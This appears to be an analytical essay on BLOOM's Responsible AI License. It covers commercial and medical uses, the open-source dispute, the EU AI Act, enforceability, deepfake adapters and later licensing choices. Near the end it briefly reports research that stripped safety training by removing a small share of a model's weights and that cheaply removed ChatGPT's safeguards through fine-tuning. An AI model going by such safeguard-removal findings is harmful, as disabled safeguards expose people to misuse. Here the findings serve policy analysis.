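Jernite and colleagues list the sources of the restrictions as the prohibited uses in BLOOM's model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and coming regulation, chiefly the draft EU AI Act. The licence's preamble adds the ethical charter as a source. The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups closely follows the draft Act's list of prohibited practices. The draft classed uses in law enforcement, asylum and the courts as high-risk and would permit them subject to checks. BigScience had no means of running such checks, and it banned these uses outright. BigScience's entry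 in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, attributes the bans to BLOOM's technical limitations and to ethical and legal concerns.

### How the terms apply to particular uses

The BLOOM licence allows a company to sell a translation service built on the model. When a user asked on Hugging Face whether BLOOM was non-commercial, in the thread *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model*, BigScience answered that the licence does not rule out commercial applications in general, but that the restrictions must carry over to any product. The company would have to include all thirteen restrictions in its customer terms. Its customers would also have to label the translations as machine-generated wherever they published them, which many would probably not expect.

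A clinic that used BLOOM to explain blood test results to patients would breach the licence, even if every explanation was accurate and a doctor had read it first. BigScience limited its ban on automated decisions to "fully automated" ones, but it did not exempt medical uses that a person reviews. The medical ban made sense for BLOOM in 2022 because the model was unreliable, but it also applies to any later derivative that has become good at the task.

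Asylum is a harder case. Suppose an adviser uses BLOOM to help a refugee draft a statement in French. The literal wording of the licence forbids this, because the adviser is generating information for use in an asylum process. But the clause's examples are about predicting that someone will commit fraud or a crime, which suggests that BigScience was worried about authorities judging people, not about people seeking help. A cautious adviser would avoid BLOOM, even though a multilingual model could be especially useful to their clients.

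If a start-up has BLOOM write a million answers and trains a small chatbot on them to make it perform like BLOOM, the chatbot is a derivative and must carry the licence's restrictions. A detector of machine-written prose trained on the same text would arguably not be a derivative, since nobody intends it to perform like BLOOM.

Companies have to settle such questions before they use a model. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* treats a counselling chatbot for students as a borderline case of medical or psychological advice that needs expert review. For a tool that recommends job applicants, it directs staff to the company's open-source office, even though a person makes the final hiring decision.

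In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that BigScience opened on Hugging Face, a researcher with the username murawaki objected to the disclosure rule. He described work on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking text and might one day help people evade censorship. The technique works only if the censor does not suspect the text, so a label stating that a machine wrote it defeats the purpose. Murawaki feared that the rule would threaten the whole research field if other developers adopted it. BigScience thanked him and promised to discuss the point.

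Under a later version of the licence, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, anyone who thinks their forbidden use is harmless can ask the model's licensor to authorise that specific case. This works when the licensor is a company with a legal department, but BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration that never became a legal entity and was already winding down when it released the model. According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, two BigScience working groups are responsible for decisions about the BLOOM licence, but it is unclear who could sign an exception today.

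### Research licences, terms of service and copyleft

The most obvious alternative to BLOOM's licence in 2022 was a research-only licence, like the one Meta used for OPT-175B. Such a licence rules out commercial use, however harmless the product. The RAIL Initiative notes that OPT's licence could also count as a Responsible AI License (RAIL), so the two types can overlap.

Terms of service may forbid much the same things as the BLOOM licence, but a provider can enforce them by cutting off customers, which Contractor and colleagues observe is easier than suing. The BLOOM licence, by contrast, has to apply to every copy people make of the model's files.

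The duty to pass on the restrictions works like copyleft, the same-terms rule of the GPL licences, except that copyleft uses the rule to preserve users' freedoms. Unlike copyleft, RAILs let a company sell its BLOOM derivative under a proprietary licence and keep its own improvements secret, provided that the contract includes the restrictions. A RAIL and the GPL cannot be combined on the same code, because version 3 of the GPL forbids adding new restrictions, whereas Apache 2.0 allows it.

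After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was open. The RAIL Initiative responded with a naming scheme for licences, in which a letter shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it as they choose if they keep the restrictions. BLOOM's licence qualifies for the prefix, unlike OPT's, and the *FAQ* calls it the first OpenRAIL-M.

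In August 2022 BigScience published a general version of the licence, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can apply to any model. It differs from the BLOOM licence mainly in wording, for example by covering "content" as well as text. Other developers later made larger changes. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped the rules on disclosing machine-generated text and on impersonation, and a template called OpenRAIL++-M dropped the duty to use the latest version of the model and left the list of restrictions blank. Users can therefore expect an OpenRAIL licence to forbid some uses, but they have to read it to find out which.

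### The dispute over the word "open"

By the usual definition, the BLOOM licence is not open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains that definition, does not accept licences that discriminate against "fields of endeavor". In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0, reproduced in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. BLOOM does not meet this definition because of its thirteen restrictions. Allowing exceptions on request would not change that, since users would still have to ask for permission. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) also concludes that the definition is incompatible with RAIL terms.

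The OSI's definition also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. BLOOM comes much closer to meeting this requirement than most open-weight models, including many whose licences allow any use. A model whose licence doesn't meet the definition can therefore still be easier to study than one that discloses too little about its training data.

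The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for software users' freedom since the 1980s, objects to the licences themselves as well as the label. In April 2026 its licensing manager called RAILs nonfree and unethical in a post quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The manager's two main complaints are that use restrictions deny people a program they might have used for the common good, and that RAILs do not require developers to publish what users need to control their own computing, such as training data and source code. The second complaint is accurate but is a weak argument against RAILs in particular, because Apache 2.0 does not require developers to publish source code either. BigScience also published far more about BLOOM than its licence required.

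The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* makes a stronger argument. If every author may ban the uses they dislike, someone who builds a system from hundreds of components has to check hundreds of licences, and may find that they don't allow the system to be used for its intended task. AI applications usually combine fewer models than that, but OpenRAIL licences differ in the uses they ban, which is how the problem could start. Contractor and colleagues foresaw this and hoped that standard clauses would limit it.

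The RAIL Initiative had conceded in its *FAQ*, well before the foundation's post, that these are not open source licences by the OSI's definition. The *FAQ* still calls them "open", because people can reuse, adapt and sell the work outside the forbidden uses, and it advises developers who prefer an open-source licence to choose one. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an article on the OSI's website, Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future thought that whether the existing definitions needed revising mattered more than whether RAILs fit them. The OSI did not revise them to accommodate RAILs, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* criticised the result as conservative, since developers already share a substantial proportion of models under such licences.

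The OSI is right that BLOOM's licence is not open source. "Open source" has had a settled meaning for decades, and people rely on it so that they don't have to read each licence. The word "open" alone has no such meaning, so the RAIL Initiative can fairly use it as long as it also mentions the restrictions.

### The EU's open-source exemption

Whether a model is open source has legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but those who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic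 risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as open source. In one passage, which is close to the OSI's position, the Commission expects a licence to allow use with no restrictions except those that ensure attribution and sharing on the same or comparable terms. A licence does not qualify if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users.

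A few paragraphs later, however, the Commission allows some use restrictions. A licence must "generally permit use for any purpose", but it may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" for areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless the second is an exception to the first.

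Several of BLOOM's restrictions would probably be acceptable under the European Commission's guidelines, such as those on harming minors, discrimination and fully automated legal decisions. The ban on disparaging anyone seems disproportionate, as does the duty to label machine text "in any context", which covers poems as well as news reports. The Commission gives no example of an acceptable restriction and does not explain whether one excessive clause would disqualify a whole licence. It acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

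According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licence rules out unethical use.

The Act covers BLOOM. Its training took more than the 10²³ operations that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, but far fewer than the threshold for systemic risk. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, which suggests that Hugging Face is BLOOM's provider. The exemption would save Hugging Face little work, because BigScience has already published most of what the documentation would have to contain.

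## Whether use restrictions prevent misuse, and what later releases chose

Whatever people call the BLOOM licence, it will reduce misuse only if most of these claims are true:

1. The terms legally bind anyone who downloads the model.
2. They also bind people who get the model from someone else.
3. Somebody can find out when a user breaks them.
4. Somebody who is entitled to act then does so.
5. The harm they prevent outweighs their cost to lawful users.

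Not all of these claims need to be true, since a licence may also deter people who merely fear a lawsuit, but each has a serious weakness.

### Whom the terms bind

An open-source licence usually relies on copyright. The owner lets people copy the work on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores the conditions is copying without permission, even if they never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that this works for AI models, because American law probably gives nobody a copyright in the weights (*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

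Henderson and Lemley's main reason is that no human wrote the numbers. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have exercised "creative control" over a work, and it compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same, because developers choose the data and methods but an algorithm sets each value. Copyright also excludes anything purely functional, which weights may well be. Weights differ from compiled software, which courts protect even though nobody typed its numbers either, because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote.

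BigScience has a slightly better argument for copyright in its model than most developers do, because its volunteers picked hundreds of sources by hand and copyright can protect an original selection of existing material. But a right in the selection of texts would not obviously extend to a model trained on them.

If copyright doesn't protect BLOOM, BigScience would have to rely on contract, arguing that users accepted the terms when they downloaded the model. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that amount to a private copyright, but courts disagree about how many. Henderson and Lemley expect use restrictions to fare better than terms that forbid competition, because a ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy as well as controlling copying. By the same reasoning, the license's ban on harassment is easier to defend than its claim over other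 models trained on BLOOM's output, since that output might have no owner.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, and someone who downloads such a copy has agreed only to the new terms. To address this, BigScience required anyone who shared the model to pass the restrictions on.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, finds this duty vague in the general version of BigScience's licence. Sharers must make the restrictions "enforceable", but the licence does not specify by whom or clearly oblige anyone to enforce them. Sharers must also "require" their users to comply, which could mean anything from including a clause to suing. Mitchell imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass him online.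 He cannot tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company if it did nothing.

Better drafting could fix some of this. Mitchell describes a stronger licence that would require developers to enforce their terms and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and would let victims sue. Courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract meant to benefit them. He points to a case in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, as a buyer of Vizio televisions, sued for source code under the GPL. But even a perfectly drafted duty would do little against someone who removes the licence and uploads the files anonymously, unless copyright protects the files.

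### Finding a breach and acting on it

BLOOM's users run it on their own machines, where BigScience can't see what they do. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) write that tools for detecting breaches are "severely lacking", even though they support licences with use restrictions and one of them, Danish Contractor, led the original proposal. Existing software can find where a project uses a licensed component but is much worse at revealing what the project does with it. McDuff and colleagues suggest "fingerprints" that identify a model, watermarks in its output and a public forum for complaints. A watermark might show that BLOOM wrote a text, but not that the text was medical advice to a real patient.

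Some breaches are public, but it is unclear who would act on them. BigScience never became a legal entity, and the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that some companies had suspended accounts, but that no model developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its use terms. Lawsuits are expensive, and Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies also fear losing. Developers that collect training data in breach of websites' terms have little reason to want a ruling that strengthens such terms.

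Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a model's licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices.

The best argument for unenforced terms is that they may still deter misuse. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat "can work surprisingly well" against people who read the terms, can be found and have something to lose. SK Telecom's internal guide refers borderline uses to the company's open-source office, which suggests he is right about that group. The same terms seem less likely to deter an anonymous harasser.

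### The cost to lawful users

The people least likely to cause harm are also the most likely to obey a licence. An article in Fortune (2023) argues that if human rights law doesn't stop somebody, a licence won't either. Meanwhile, the refugee's adviser and the researcher on hidden messages have to change their plans or ask a lawyer. Kate Downing, a lawyer, argued in a 2023 post on her website that AI licensing can't balance "open" with "responsible". Henderson and Lemley cite her among those who had already questioned whether such terms are enforceable.

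Supporters of use restrictions reasonably argue that a developer knows a model's particular weaknesses and can respond to them faster than a legislature. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an error-prone translation system, which is harmless for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents. It would be hard to draw that line for every model in a general law.

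The other reply is that without restrictions some developers would not release anything. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had used these licences, and a common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. If a licence persuades a worried team to publish, lawful users gain a model they would not otherwise have had, though this benefit comes from reassuring the developer rather than from preventing misuse. Mitchell wonders how far the BigScience terms were meant to express concern rather than to stop abuse.

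Some of the license's use restrictions are probably more useful than others. A warning against relying on BLOOM for medical advice may have helped a careful company in 2022, but a ban on breaking the law adds very little to the law itself.

### Stable Diffusion as a test

Misuse of text models is hard to count because the text rarely shows which model wrote it. There is better evidence for image models such as Stable Diffusion, which uses a licence adapted from BLOOM's. Users publish modified versions of the model in public libraries, often under the name of the person depicted.

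Most of these versions are adapters, small add-on files that teach a model a new face or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card can be enough to make one. It counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024. The tag also covers less famous people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used Civitai's flag for real people and reached a similar number, 33,804 of 221,304 adapters.

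Not all of these derive from Stable Diffusion, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller set by hand. It included versions of Flux, a newer image generator from another company. These are the versions made to depict identifiable people:

| Base model | On Hugging Face | On Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

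About 96% of them depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had consented.

Not all of these necessarily breach the licence. Stable Diffusion's version dropped BigScience's ban on impersonation, so a harmless portrait of an actor may be allowed. Henderson and Lemley read that version's bans on harassment and on exploiting vulnerable groups as covering sexual images made without consent, and they call open image generators "perfect test cases" for a lawsuit. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% also carried the tag "sexy", which suggests that their uploaders intended them for sexual images.

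The counts show that the licence did not prevent a large, open trade in such models. They cannot prove that it had no effect, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The uploaders advertised what they had made, so detection was not the main obstacle to enforcement.

### Removal by hosting platforms

The table above also suggests that the rules of the sites hosting models might work better than licences. Among versions of Stable Diffusion, the share made to depict real people was about 40 times higher on Civitai than on Hugging Face, and for Flux it was more than twice as high. A base model's licence is the same wherever people share its versions, so the licences cannot explain the gap. Hugging Face forbade content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rules at the time restricted sexual example images but did not clearly forbid the models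 themselves. The comparison is rough, because Civitai attracts image hobbyists and the researchers counted only adapters there.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new legislation and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Neither depends on a model licence. The payment companies could threaten Civitai's income immediately, and no licensor had tried to do the same.

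Users responded by copying the banned models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, despite its rules. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that almost all the sexual image models shared there came through a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them. The study concludes that platforms should concentrate on stopping publication. Hawkins and colleagues provide some support for this. They found no models designed for photorealistic images of children on Civitai, which had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

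Platforms can be inconsistent in what they remove, and they answer to their owners. 404 Media reported that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model after singing imitations of Xi Jinping had appeared on the site, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. One of the grounds was that separate software used to build the model had its own terms, which prohibited making models for political purposes. Use terms can therefore have some effect even if no licensor sues, because they give a host a reason to delete a model. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would put these decisions under a company that earns money when people run models on its chips.

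### The case for dropping restrictions, and the case for withholding weights

One alternative is to release models without use restrictions. The worst acts on BigScience's list, such as harming children, are already crimes, and the licence adds only a private penalty that nobody has imposed. Where the list goes beyond the law, a few hundred volunteers are making rules for everyone else. Henderson and Lemley would let legislators separate good uses from bad, partly because private terms can deter honest researchers.

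*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warns that strict government licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands. Howard is not writing about clauses like BLOOM's, but a developer that could enforce such clauses on every later user would hold some of the power he worries about. The case for unrestricted release is weakest in the period before legislators act, which for sexual deepfakes lasted years.

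The opposite approach is to withhold the weights of dangerous models, so that the company can at least close the accounts of people who misuse them. Once the weights are released, the developer can't recall copies, and a determined user can remove the built-in safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safety training. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, a single user who ignores the licence could cause that harm, and a lawsuit afterwards wouldn't undo it.

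This argument is strong for models with that kind of ability and weak for the rest. It hardly applied to BLOOM, which was worse than its competitors at most things. Keeping weights private also provides limited security, since researchers removed ChatGPT's safeguards for under a dollar through OpenAI's own customisation service. Withholding weights gives up the outside scrutiny that BigScience set out to provide. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to treating the choice as simply "open" or "closed", since a developer can release some components and keep others. They are right, but releasing the weights is the one step that nobody can reverse.

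Governments have not settled on a policy either. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review omits the models that most need a check before release.

### How many models carry use restrictions

Both papers by McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face:

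| Date | Models under RAILs | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models with use restrictions nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share halved because the total number of licensed models grew from 174,163 to almost 650,000. If the counts are comparable, only about 8% of the models added in that period had use restrictions. The phrase "growing adoption" in the 2025 paper is true of the number but not the share.

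The 2024 and 2025 counts are not quite comparable. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues listed 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately from RAILs, although that licence also restricts use. Including those models raises that year's share to 26%. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues counted all licences with use restrictions as RAILs, so the real fall was probably a little larger than the table suggests. More than a million other models on the site had no stated licence.

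Not every model under a RAIL represents a separate decision to use one. Image generators were the most common type under a RAIL in 2024 because anyone who shares a version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions. Much of the early growth may therefore reflect one popular model. When hobbyists and companies move to a base model with a different licence, fewer new models carry a RAIL.

Some developers choose to add restrictions. In 14 months, people created 308 licences on a website that lets them assemble their own RAIL from standard clauses. The most popular kind allowed only research, which is stricter than anything BigScience wanted.

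### What the main open-weight families chose

The largest developers have mostly moved away from BigScience's approach:

| Family | Terms on use |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own licence with a list of prohibited uses, which Llama 4 kept in April 2025 |
| Gemma (Google) | A list of prohibited uses until Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0 in April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | A list of prohibited uses for V2 and the first V3; the permissive MIT licence since R1 in January 2025 |
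| Qwen (Alibaba) | No list for most models, which are under Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral | No list for the models under Apache 2.0; research-only terms for some others |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 since the first release in August 2025, with a short policy asking users to obey the law |

DeepSeek and Google made the clearest licence changes. DeepSeek said it wanted clear open access, and it explicitly let people train other models on R1's output. BLOOM's licence allows this only if the new model carries the same restrictions. Google presented Gemma's new licence as a response to developers' feedback. Competition probably mattered too, since a company choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one whose licence its lawyers already know. Even Apertus, BLOOM's closest successor, uses Apache 2.0.

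When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm people in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited its developer guides and the high-risk uses that Llama 2's policy prohibits. Henderson and Lemley quote this answer to illustrate a confidence in private enforcement that they think policymakers should distrust.

OpenAI's main precaution with gpt-oss was a test before release. It fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and published the original weights after concluding that even this version fell below its threshold for high risk.
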